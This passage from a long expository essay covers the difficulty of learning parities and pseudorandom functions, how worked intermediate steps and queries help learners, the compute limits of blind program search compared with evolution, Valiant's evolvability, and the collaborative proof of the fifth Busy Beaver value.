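Barak and colleagues trained networks without such a special design on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four determined the answer. They tried 15 designs, including networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, and trained each with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four step sizes tested.

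The number of steps grew roughly like n to a power proportional to k, as in the lower bound. But even the largest of these puzzles has only 27,405 possible sets, which a computer can test almost instantly. On larger problems, the number of steps grew more steeply with n.

In most designs, accuracy stays near 50 per cent for most of training and then suddenly rises to 100. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that the networks learn gradually during the flat period rather than guessing at random until they succeed. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, whereas random guessing is at least as likely to succeed on the first try as on any later one. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on the training examples. Measurements inside the networks showed steady progress while accuracy was still flat.

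The progress comes from a slight correlation between majority votes and parities. A neuron whose weights all start equal takes a majority vote, since it is active when most of its inputs are 1. This vote is slightly correlated with the parity of any odd number of bits, and the correlation is stronger for smaller sets. If k is even, the gradient for a relevant bit depends on the correlation with the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits, while the gradient for an irrelevant bit depends on the weaker correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits. The weights on the relevant bits therefore change faster.

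With four relevant bits among about 30, roughly 100,000 examples are enough to detect the difference. With 10 relevant bits among 100, the correlation is smaller than one in ten million, and detecting it takes more than 10^14 examples. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need on the order of n^(k−1) gradient steps, which would be 10^18 in this case, ignoring constants. So gradient descent has some guidance on parity, but following it takes about as much computation as an exhaustive search.

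Barak and colleagues found that adding neurons to a network shortened training only up to a point. But *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) found that wider networks could also learn from fewer examples, because each extra neuron is another chance to start close to the right bits. The paper describes network size, data, training time and luck as partial substitutes for one another. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that even when a small network can represent a parity, noisy gradients may show no trace of it unless the network is much wider.

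### Wrong labels and small samples

Gaussian elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. With 1,000 input bits and 10 per cent of labels wrong, the chance that 1,000 random equations are all correct is about 2 × 10^(−46). Gradient descent uses averages, which are less sensitive to occasional errors, and the networks that Barak and colleagues trained on small puzzles could still learn from noisy labels.

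The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm reduces the number of additions by pairing examples that agree on a whole block of bits, so that a single addition removes the block. Its running time is about 2^(n/log n), ignoring a constant in the exponent, which is less than 2^n but far from polynomial. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) calls it a major unsolved problem to find a substantially faster algorithm or prove that none exists. It also proves that an efficient way to estimate, even roughly, how many bits matter would give an efficient way to find them.

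Elimination also can't single out the right parity when there are fewer examples than input bits, because many parities then fit the data. If the right one depends on only k of the n bits, the learner can look for the parity that uses the fewest bits. *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) gives the best known running time for very small samples as about n^(k/2), and credits the method to Dan Spielman. For 10 relevant bits among 100, one can list the labels that each set of five bits would produce on the sample, then look for two sets whose labels add up, modulo 2, to the observed labels. There are about 75 million sets of five, compared with 17 trillion sets of ten.

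*On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) achieves similar savings on samples with a few wrong labels, by guessing which labels are wrong and checking the result on new examples. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) gives faster methods for low error rates. But researchers generally believe that every method needs a running time of n to a power proportional to k, even if wrong labels are quite rare.

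### Rough and flat landscapes

Neural networks with the right weights can compute pseudorandom functions exactly. One conjecture about why gradient descent fails is that the loss landscape, which is the network's error as a function of its weights, oscillates so sharply around those weights that any gradient method gets stuck in local minima or wanders for an exponentially long time.

If one-way functions exist, gradient descent fails on pseudorandom functions, because every efficient method does. The explanation for this failure is more doubtful. In the parity experiments, the networks followed a real but extremely shallow slope, which suggests that the main obstacle is flatness. However, parity is only a partial test, because Gaussian elimination can learn it, so it isn't pseudorandom. The experiments were also small.

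By definition, no efficient computation can distinguish a pseudorandom function's labels from random ones. Calculating gradients is an efficient computation, so training behaves as if the labels were random, whatever the shape of the loss landscape near the solution.

The loss landscape near the solution can be smooth. Suppose a network contains a fixed copy of the function and multiplies its output by one adjustable weight, w. The average squared error is then proportional to (w − 1)², a parabola with its minimum at the correct weight, w = 1. The conjecture is therefore false for some networks, though it might hold for typical ones.

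### Showing the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if each example includes the intermediate steps. Suppose the label is the parity of 10 bits out of 100, and each example lists the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. To find the first two bits, the learner only has to choose among 4,950 pairs. The parity of the right pair always matches the first result, while the parity of a wrong pair matches it half the time, so even a statistical query learner can find the right pair by testing each one. Each later result combines the previous one with a single new bit, which leaves fewer than 100 candidates. In total, the learner tests at most 5,706 candidates, instead of the 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of ten bits.

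The search takes longer when each step covers more bits. If the examples show only the parity of the first four, seven and ten relevant bits, the learner may have to test about 4.2 million candidates. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) calls the number of steps that the examples have to show "length complexity", and proves that parity has a general trade-off between the number of steps and the length of the search.

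Malach's main theorem extends the idea to every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. We can convert any such calculation into a circuit whose gates are all half-spaces. If the examples include every gate's output, the learner can learn the gates one at a time, which is easy. Malach's learner produces one symbol at a time, as a language model does, and can use its earlier outputs to choose the next one. For parity, the number of steps only needs to grow as log n.

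Malach also trained a fairly simple network with 775 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers, using worked solutions that showed every step. It got 96.9 per cent of 1,000 new problems exactly right, while the much larger GPT-4 had scored 5.3 per cent in an earlier test. The comparison is uneven, because GPT-4 is a general model and Malach's network was trained on three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers. But the experiment shows that a simple network can learn a complete method from worked examples.

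In Malach's theorem, the learner has a separate rule for each step, so longer calculations require more examples. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* shows that using the same rule at every step removes most of this increase. When the training examples include the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps, and training takes polynomial time if the one-step rule is easy to fit to data.

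The paper applies this to Turing machines. A machine with 1,000 states follows a table with 3,000 entries, one for each combination of state and tape symbol (0, 1 or blank). Each entry specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, so there are about 10^11,334 possible tables, far too many for a blind search to get through. But if the examples record every step of the computation, the learner can read off each entry when the machine uses it.

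*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* proves, under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, that no polynomial-time learner can always succeed from final answers alone, even when the one-step rule is a single half-space. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to the square of the number of weights would be enough, however many steps the calculation takes. Showing the learner the intermediate steps reduces the computation it needs, as extra data does in the trade-off between data and time that Blanc and colleagues proved.

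These theorems assume that someone can supply the intermediate steps, which normally means having a program that already solves the problem. Malach acknowledges that such data may be difficult or impossible to get. The theorems are therefore much more useful for teaching a machine what people already know how to do than for finding a program that nobody has. Partial solutions can still shorten the search. In an example from *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, revealing part of the reasoning turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one. With 100 input bits, this cuts the number of candidates from 161,700 to 4,950.

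### Steps from several sources

Developers usually train language models on worked solutions from many sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) proves that mixing sources can make learning hard again, even if every step is correct and all the sources agree on the answers.

Two sources of worked solutions can be enough to make the intermediate steps useless to a learner. The proof computes the decryption function of Regev's lattice cipher in two ways, each as a list of simple checks followed by an answer. In the first source's method, every check gives 1 whenever the answer is 1, and in the second's, every check gives 0 whenever the answer is 0. If the first source solves only the problems whose answer is 1, and the second solves the rest, every check equals the answer. A learner that succeeded with these solutions could therefore succeed with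 the answers alone, and would break the cipher. Telling the learner who wrote each solution doesn't help, because that also follows from the answer.

Another construction covers the case where a randomly chosen source solves each problem and the solutions don't show which source wrote them. Exactly one check gives 1 when the answer is 1, and none does when the answer is 0. The sources all use the same checks but start at different points in the list, so in the mixture the single 1 is equally likely to appear at any position. The proof needs the number of sources to grow with the size of the problem, though it can grow very slowly. The same function would be easy to learn from a modest number of solutions by a single source.

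Both proofs assume either that certain problems on general lattices are very hard even for quantum computers, or that a simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists. The structured-lattice attack of November 2026 doesn't affect the lattice assumption. The constructions are artificial, and Joshi and colleagues note that models do benefit from mixed sources in practice. They also show that for noisy parity, the intermediate steps can reveal the rule even when the learner can't predict which source will solve a given problem.

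A learner can avoid the difficulty by choosing which solutions to request. It requests a small batch from one source and trains a predictor that is right about three quarters of the time. It then requests another batch, possibly from a different source, that concentrates on the examples the predictor got wrong. Boosting combines the resulting predictors into an accurate one. Higher accuracy doesn't require larger batches, and the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of labelled examples.

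### Asking about chosen inputs

Parity is easy to learn without any worked solutions if the learner can make membership queries, which let it choose inputs and ask for their labels. If the labels are correct, the label of an input with a 1 in one position and 0s everywhere else shows whether that bit counts. Learning a parity function on 100 bits therefore takes at most 100 queries.

A learner that can choose its inputs can also cope with noisy labels. To test a bit, it asks for the labels of a random input and of the same input with that bit flipped. The correct labels differ only if the parity depends on that bit. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, independently, a pair gives the wrong result 18 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote over 50 pairs for each of 100 bits requires 10,000 labels, and the chance of any mistake is below one in a thousand. Nobody knows a polynomial-time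 method for the same task that uses only random examples.

The questions help because the learner can change one bit while keeping all the others fixed, whereas two random examples almost never differ in only one bit. Questions don't help with pseudorandom functions, but intermediate steps do. Malach's theorem applies to any efficient calculation, including encryption, so a cipher would not stay secure for long if an attacker could see the output of every gate.

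## The computing power blind search would need, and the case of evolution

A blind search for a program that nobody has can't use worked steps or answered questions, and has to try about 2^l candidates of length l bits. Today's largest computing jobs could search programs of fewer than 100 bits, and the energy of the Sun wouldn't extend the search much beyond 300 bits. Evolution can't have been a blind search, because it produced human intelligence with far less computation than a blind search would need.

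### Budgets in bits

The largest computing jobs in AI are the training runs of language models. Epoch AI, which tracks these runs, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some newer models may have used more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the largest ones probably used more, and takes 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Claude Fable 5.0. The uncertainty hardly matters for blind search, because doubling the budget lets it cover programs only one bit longer.

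Training Grok 4 took about 2^89 operations. With that much compute, a search that needed only one operation to test each program could test all programs of about 89 bits, the length of 11 characters of text. If each program took a million operations, the limit would be 69 bits. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which raises the limit by 2.3 bits a year.

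Energy sets a firmer limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^44 joules in ten billion years, enough for 4 × 10^64 erasures, or 2^215. An ordinary computer erases at least one bit for each program it tries, so a blind search using all that energy could get through programs of about 215 bits at most. If training runs keep growing at the recent rate, a single run would need more energy than this in about 54 years, so the growth has to stop well before then.

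| Budget | Operations | Program length at one operation each | Program length at a million operations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026, at most | 10^26 | 86 bits | 66 bits |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 89 bits | 69 bits |
| The Sun for ten billion years, at room temperature | 4 × 10^64 | 215 bits | 195 bits |
| 10^23 such stars, with computers nearly as cold as empty space | 5 × 10^89 | 298 bits | 278 bits |

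Better engineering would not help much. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, uses roughly 240 million times Landauer's minimum energy for each arithmetic operation. Closing that gap entirely would let blind search cover programs only about 28 bits longer.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid erasing any. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can keep a record of its steps, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear the record. Such a reversible computer could use far less energy per step, but quantum mechanics still limits how many steps per second a given amount of energy can support. If the Sun's entire mass were converted into the energy of a computer running at that limit, the computer could take about 3 × 10^98 steps, or 2^327, in ten billion years.

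Quantum computers offer a larger saving. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds an acceptable candidate among N in about √N steps, which halves the exponent. If each test took one step, a quantum computer running a billion steps a second could search all programs of about 110 bits in a year, compared with about 55 bits for an ordinary computer of the same speed. But a 1,000-bit program would still need about 2^500 steps, and nobody can improve on Grover's method when the only available information is whether each candidate passes. The quantum computer also has to run the whole test internally, so it can't try candidates in the real world.

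### What the genome says about program length

These limits would matter less if a program of 200 bits could be intelligent. Nobody knows how long the shortest intelligent program is, but the human genome gives a rough idea of how much information evolution used. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it takes up at most 6.2 billion bits, or just under 800 megabytes. Much of that is repetitive or has no known function. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012) cites estimates of between 200 and 800 million bits for the useful part. Even at the low estimate, the number of possible programs of that length has about 60 million digits.

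The shortest intelligent program could be shorter than the genome. Most genes help to build and run a body, which a program on a computer doesn't need. Natural selection also puts little pressure on animals to have the shortest possible genome, and an entirely different design might be much simpler. Raj acknowledges that the smallest program that learns as well as a person could be a very different size.

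The genome's size isn't strictly an upper bound on the length of the program either. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, so a program that grew a brain from a genome would also have to include the relevant chemistry. People also spend decades learning from their surroundings and culture, which the genome doesn't contain. A short learning program might therefore be enough, but only if it had an environment to learn from.

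How long a blind search takes depends on the share of programs that work, which can be much larger than a working program's length suggests. If 900 bits of a 1,000-bit program can take any value without breaking it, then one program in 2^100 works, and the search needs about 2^100 trials. Genomes also have many bits that can vary, since people differ at millions of positions and nearly everyone can think. Even so, the Sun's 2^215 would be enough only if the number of bits that have to be right were at most about a millionth of the lowest estimate of the genome's useful information.

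### A lifetime for each candidate

A million operations is also a very low estimate of the computation needed to test intelligence. A newborn child would fail any exam, and the child needs years of experience before anyone can tell what they can learn. Raj assumes that it takes 25 years to judge whether a candidate can learn what an average person learns in that time.

Suppose that running a candidate program takes 10^15 operations a second, the figure the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses for a human brain. Giving it 25 years of experience then takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. All the computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for roughly 630 such tests, which would cover the programs of about nine bits. The Sun's computing budget would be enough to cover programs of 135 bits.

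The search could save most of this computation by giving up early on hopeless candidates. Programs that print nothing, or the same symbol forever, take almost no time to reject. Slow learners are harder to screen, because for a while they look just like programs that don't learn at all. For example, a one-minute test would reject a human newborn along with the programs that never learn.

Raj also works out what a guided search would cost under the same assumption. The target is an agent of 400 million bits, and the search builds it 30 bits at a time. At each stage it tries all 2^30 ways of adding 30 bits, about a billion, and keeps the best. Tests get longer as the agent grows, reaching 25 years at the end. The total cost is

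½ · 2^R · κ · C²/R,

where C is the length of the agent, R is the number of bits added at each stage, and κ is the testing time per bit. This comes to about 1.7 × 10^17 years of experience. With a billion agents living at once, the search would take 170 million years.

That is slow, but a blind search for the same agent would need roughly 2^400,000,000 lifetimes. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that every correct block of 30 bits makes the agent noticeably better. If an improvement required 40 bits at once, the number of lifetimes needed would rise about 770-fold. The model also treats the positions of the new bits as known. There are more than 10^225 ways to choose 30 positions among 400 million, so having to find the right ones too would make the search hopeless. Raj's calculation illustrates how much depends on the size of the steps, but it isn't evidence about how large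 they really are.

### How much computing evolution used

Evolution is the only search known to have produced human-level intelligence without starting from something that already had it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They count neurons, on the grounds that judging an animal's intelligence requires simulating its brain. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons, which they raise to 10^25 to cover all other animals.

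The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and a standard electrical model takes 1.2 million. More detailed models would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the electrical model, while models that treat groups of neurons together might take a hundredth or a thousandth as many as the simple one. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required computing speed by a billion.

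Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a computer would have to sustain between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second for the whole year, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. The lower end of the range looks about 1,000 times too low, because their assumptions give 10^34 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^41 in total, even at one operation a second for each neuron.

Cotra reached almost the same total by a different method in a 2020 report on AI timelines. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises the calculation. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, the typical animal was something like a tiny worm, and about 10^21 of them were alive at once. Each worm's brain might perform 10^4 operations a second. The product is 10^41 operations. Cotra used this as the median of one of several estimates of the computation that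 might be needed to train a transformative AI system, and gave that estimate a tenth of the weight in the overall forecast.

Performing 10^41 operations would take about 2 × 10^14 times the computation used to train Grok 4. If the computation used in training runs could keep growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level in a little over 20 years.

For a blind search, though, 10^41 operations is tiny. It is about 2^136, and each letter of DNA carries two bits, so that many operations wouldn't be enough to list every 69-letter DNA sequence. The protein-coding part of a typical human gene is more than a thousand letters long. Eric Baum makes a similar argument from his estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Even the higher figure is smaller than the number of 67-letter sequences.

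Natural selection avoids an exponentially long search by keeping partial successes. An animal that can barely tell light from dark leaves slightly more offspring than one that can't, and later generations start from there. Sex makes this faster, because offspring can inherit improvements that arose in different ancestors. In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, where each part of the genome contributes separately to fitness, a population gains about one bit of information per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it, where G is the length of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

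So evolution is evidence that a guided search can find intelligence, but not that a blind one can. How much this should encourage engineers depends on whether 10^41 is close to the amount of computation such a guided search needs.

### The cost of a world

Both estimates count only brain activity. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects that neurons have no special place in natural selection, because an animal's survival and reproduction depend just as much on its heart, its digestion and the weather. On this view, a computer that repeated evolution would have to simulate bodies and their environment as well, down to the molecules.

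The post estimates that the simulation would take 10^70 operations, but the assumptions it lists multiply to about 10^60: 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, a factor of a million for everything else, and one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. One operation per second is far too few, because simulations of molecules usually advance about a femtosecond at a time, which means 10^15 steps for each simulated second. A simulation on that scale would therefore take at least 10^75 operations, more than an ordinary computer running on the Sun's output could perform.

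Intelligence seems unlikely to depend on simulating every molecule correctly. If we used as much computing for the environment as for the brains, it would take about 10^25 operations for each simulated second. Divided over the surface of the Earth, that would give every ten-metre square about 2 × 10^12 operations a second, roughly what a good graphics card provides and plenty for a detailed landscape with realistic movement. But if every worm needs rich surroundings of its own, each of the 10^21 worms would get only 10,000 operations a second. Providing each with 10^11 a second would raise the total for the whole simulation to about 10^48 operations.

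Shulman and Bostrom think that the best environment for evolving intelligence would probably not resemble nature very closely. It might be an abstract world designed to reward reasoning, and it might take very little computation to run. They also consider giving the evolving programs robot bodies, so that the real world could serve as the environment and nobody would have to simulate one. But the real world can't be sped up, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

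### We could only have evolved where evolution worked

Evolution may nearly always fail to produce intelligence, and Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case in which only one planet with life in 10^1000 ever produces human-level intelligence. Even then, anyone who wondered how often intelligence evolves would live on a planet where it had. A computer repeating evolution would need about 10^1000 runs, requiring 10^1041 operations instead of 10^41.

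Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence tells us anything here. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles:

- The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group finds that evolution succeeded on its planet, whether this is common or rare, so the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way.
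- The self-indication assumption is that your existence favours theories on which there are more observers like you. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10^1000 times as many such observers as in the extreme case, so the theory that it evolves easily becomes 10^1000 times more likely relative to the other.

The second principle practically settles the matter, since no realistic evidence could outweigh a factor of 10^1000. Many people will think this is too good to be true. The same principle makes you certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, if you already thought it possible.

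Those who accept only the first principle need evidence that doesn't depend on the luck that may have produced us. An ability that evolved outside our own ancestry provides such evidence, because we would be here whether or not it had appeared. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also impressively clever. It therefore seems unlikely that evolving from a wormlike animal into one that learns and uses tools takes extraordinary luck.

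Evolution may still have needed luck at earlier and later steps. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very unlikely to evolve. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, although the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended to other tasks. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, the evolutionary record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but rules out many of the specific ways it could be hard.

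Reproducing luck on this scale might also take less computation than it seems. Suppose intelligence requires ten unlikely steps in sequence, and only one planet in 10^20 completes them in time. As long as success remains unlikely, the chance of completing all ten grows as the tenth power of the time available. A planet with 100 times as long would therefore have a reasonable chance, because it would keep the steps it had already completed. Reproducing the luck would then take about 100 times as much computation, rather than 10^20 times. If there were only one unlikely step, however, it would take about 10^20 times as much, and we don't know how many such steps there were.

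### How wasteful evolution was

Other considerations lower the estimate of the computing power needed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection doesn't favor intelligence for its own sake. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from being clever. Much selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep occurring. An engineer could avoid all of this by selecting directly for performance on a series of increasingly hard tests.

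They suggest that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and say they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. The range is too wide to show how much computing power the search would need. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off their highest total, 3 × 10^51, leaves about as many operations as today's largest training runs use. Taking the same amount off Cotra's 10^41 leaves 10^16, enough to run a human-sized brain for only ten seconds, so a saving of 25 orders of magnitude must be too large for that estimate.

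Some individual reductions are easier to estimate. If a well-designed test could evaluate a candidate in an hour instead of 25 years, it would reduce the computation by about five orders of magnitude. Gradient descent could reduce it more. A mutation tests one or a few changes to a brain, while a gradient shows how to adjust every weight in a network at once. In the best case, the reduction is proportional to the number of weights, which would be ten orders of magnitude for a network with ten billion weights. Together these would reduce 10^41 to 10^26. Both estimates are optimistic, since an hour is very little time to evaluate a learner, and gradients can be almost useless, as they are for learning parity functions.

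The computing power used to train today's language models isn't a fair measure of these savings, because the models learn from text written by people. They therefore start with a great deal that evolution and human culture had already produced.

### Is designing an intelligent agent a hard problem in itself?

The idea that Earth was lucky has led some people to a more pessimistic argument, which they have debated online. Suppose we score every program by its intelligence, using something like Legg and Hutter's measure with a penalty for slowness. Designing an intelligent agent then means finding a program with a high score. They compare such an agent to a fast method for an NP-complete problem. Either could be used to solve a great many other problems, which is a reason to doubt that either is easy to find. Predicting data with a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction also takes exponential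 time by the obvious method, but would be tractable with a device that solved NP-complete problems. These parallels suggest that the time needed to find an intelligent program grows exponentially with its length.

Human brains are not a counterexample, because the claim concerns the time needed to find an intelligent program, not to run one. Evolution did find such a program in much less than exponential time. According to the argument, this was luck, and only beings produced by such luck exist to observe it.

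The fossil record seems to conflict with the idea that human intelligence depended on a very unlikely step. If such a step became possible only once there were apes, we would expect it to take a large part of the time the Earth has left, which is hundreds of millions of years, but the change from ape to human took a few million. The proposed explanation is that intelligence has two parts. The hard part could have appeared at any time over a very long period, and happened to appear in one of our recent ancestors. The easy part had been evolving all along with a crude substitute for the hard part, and natural selection quickly adapted it to the real one. If so, engineers should give up on designing intelligence from scratch and copy the hard part from the brain.

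Critics pointed out that exponential growth describes what happens as programs get longer, whereas human-level intelligence is a fixed target that may lie within reach. The argument's proponent accepted this, and said that a definite answer would take much more work. Critics also pointed out that we only need a program that is good enough, not the most intelligent one of a given length. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes every day, although finding the best route is NP-hard. This objection has limits, because for some NP-hard problems even a roughly correct answer is NP-hard to find.

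Another objection is that the last step to human intelligence may not have been the difficult one. Computers mastered chess and complicated scheduling, which no chimpanzee can do, well before they could recognise objects or move around a cluttered room as chimpanzees do.

One critic pointed out that even if the first human brain was a fluke, embryos reliably grow new ones from a modest amount of genetic information, and scientists can study how. This is consistent with the argument, which also supports studying the brain, but it makes the conclusion much less pessimistic.

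On the whole, the argument describes a possibility without giving much reason to believe it. Nobody has derived the hardness of designing an agent from P ≠ NP or any other standard assumption. Doing so would require showing both that intelligent programs are rare and that no series of partial successes leads to them.

### What mutation and selection can reach

Leslie Valiant developed a mathematical account of when such a trail exists. His theory of "evolvability", published in full in 2009, treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism responds to each situation with yes or no, and an ideal function gives the best response. The organism's performance is the share of situations in which it responds correctly minus the share in which it responds incorrectly, so a perfect organism scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0.

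In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and each faces a limited number of random situations. If any mutants perform noticeably better than their parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, one that performs about equally well replaces it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process reaches nearly perfect performance for every ideal function in the class, using numbers of mutants, situations and generations that grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

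Suppose the ideal response is "bits 1 and 2 are both 1", all inputs are equally likely, and mutations can add, remove or replace one condition. An organism that looks only at bit 3 scores 0. Replacing bit 3 with bit 1 raises the score to 0.5, because the organism is now wrong only when bit 1 is 1 and bit 2 is 0. Adding bit 2 then raises it to 1. If a mutation adds bit 4 instead, the score stays at 0.5, and a later mutation can replace bit 4 with bit 2. Valiant proved that every AND with no negated conditions is evolvable when all inputs are equally likely.

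Parity functions aren't evolvable, because no mutant does better than another until one has all the bits right.

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability is equivalent to learning from a kind of statistical query. A class is evolvable if and only if a learner can learn it by querying only the ideal function's correlations with functions that the learner chooses. A learner that can query correlations can imitate selection, because an organism's performance is itself a correlation. For the converse, Feldman designed mutations that carry out the learner's queries. A mutant mixes a little of the chosen function into its behaviour, and its survival depends on whether the correlation is high enough. The surviving genome records the answer, and the next mutations depend on it.

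If the distribution of inputs is fixed and known, correlations are as useful as any other statistical queries, so everything a statistical query learner can learn is evolvable. Otherwise, correlations are weaker. Feldman showed in 2011 that even ANDs aren't evolvable by a mechanism that has to work for every distribution. The striking-out method learns ANDs easily from the inputs with label 1, but a learner restricted to correlations can't single those inputs out directly.

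The theory gives a precise meaning to the claim that evolution is a guided search, and shows how limited the guidance is. If Valiant's model is roughly right and our ancestors weren't extremely lucky, then whatever evolution had to discover about building a brain can be learned from averages alone. This is encouraging for gradient descent, which also works mainly from averages. But Feldman designed his mutations for the purpose, and nobody has shown that DNA mutates in a similar way. The model also assumes one ideal function that never changes, whereas real animals keep changing the conditions that others have to adapt to. And "polynomial" is a loose standard that a process needing 10^41 operations could easily meet.

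## What program search has found in practice

Nobody has run a program search at close to the scale of evolution. Past searches used days or weeks of ordinary computing, so they found only short programs unless something guided them. The most thorough blind search so far covered every Turing machine with five states and two symbols.

### The fifth Busy Beaver value

A five-state Turing machine with two symbols follows a table of ten entries. Each entry has 21 options, because it can either stop the machine or give one of 20 combinations of symbol to write, direction to move and next state. There are therefore 21^10 such machines, about 16.7 trillion, and specifying one takes about 44 bits.

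In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape and still stop. The longest run for n states, written S(n), is 6 steps for two states, 21 for three and 107 for four. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock searched for about ten days and found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration of several hundred people, most of them without academic posts, proved in 2024 that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping.

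The proof covers all 16.7 trillion machines without examining each one separately. It starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches an entry that hasn't been filled in. The enumeration branches only at that point, creating one new machine for each way of filling in the entry. Suppose the first entry makes the machine write a 0, move right and stay in the same state. The machine then moves right along the blank tape forever and never uses the other nine entries, so one check covers all 21^9 machines that begin this way, about 794 billion.

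Symmetry shrinks the search further. Renaming the states makes no difference to what a machine does, so the enumeration introduces new states in a fixed order. It also skips machines that first move left, because each is the mirror image of one that first moves right. In total, 181,385,789 machines remain, about one for every 92,000 at the start.

The collaboration then had to decide whether each of these machines halts. Running a machine can't prove that it never halts, and no algorithm can decide every case, so the collaboration wrote many partial algorithms, called deciders. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) explains that a decider returns "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown", and that each is designed to detect one kind of endless behaviour.

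| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine briefly, to catch early stops and simple loops | 175,373,810 |
| Listing the short patterns that can appear on the tape | 6,005,142 |
| More elaborate descriptions of the tape | 6,617 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Converting the machine into one already settled | 24 |
| Writing an individual proof | 13 |

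The methods based on patterns and descriptions try to prove that a machine runs forever by finding a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops.

The 13 individual proofs were by far the most laborious. One of these machines settles into a loop only after more than 5.4 × 10^51 steps, which would take about 10^29 years at 10^15 steps a second. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines of Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs.

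Computing was a very small part of the work. A laptop first took about 13 hours to check the complete proof, including the enumeration, and a later version takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Running all 133 million non-halting machines for 47,176,870 steps each would take about 6 × 10^15 steps, or six seconds on a computer that performs 10^15 steps a second. But nobody could know in advance that a machine still running after 47,176,870 steps would never stop.

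Adding one state makes the problem much harder. The same enumeration leaves about 33 billion six-state machines, of which about 1,214 were still undecided in 2025. One of these, Antihydra, stops only if a conjecture about a particular sequence is false. The sequence starts with 8, and each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd x by (3x − 1)/2. The conjecture is that, however far the sequence is continued, it never contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they are partly joking, since another researcher wrongly made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990.

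A search for a useful program can avoid most of this trouble by giving up on each candidate after a time limit, as Levin search does in each round. It loses little by missing a program that needs 10^51 steps. But the enumeration could skip so many machines only because every machine starts on the same blank tape. A program that has to handle many different inputs will use more of its table, so a search for one could skip far fewer candidates.

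### Evolving learning algorithms from empty programs

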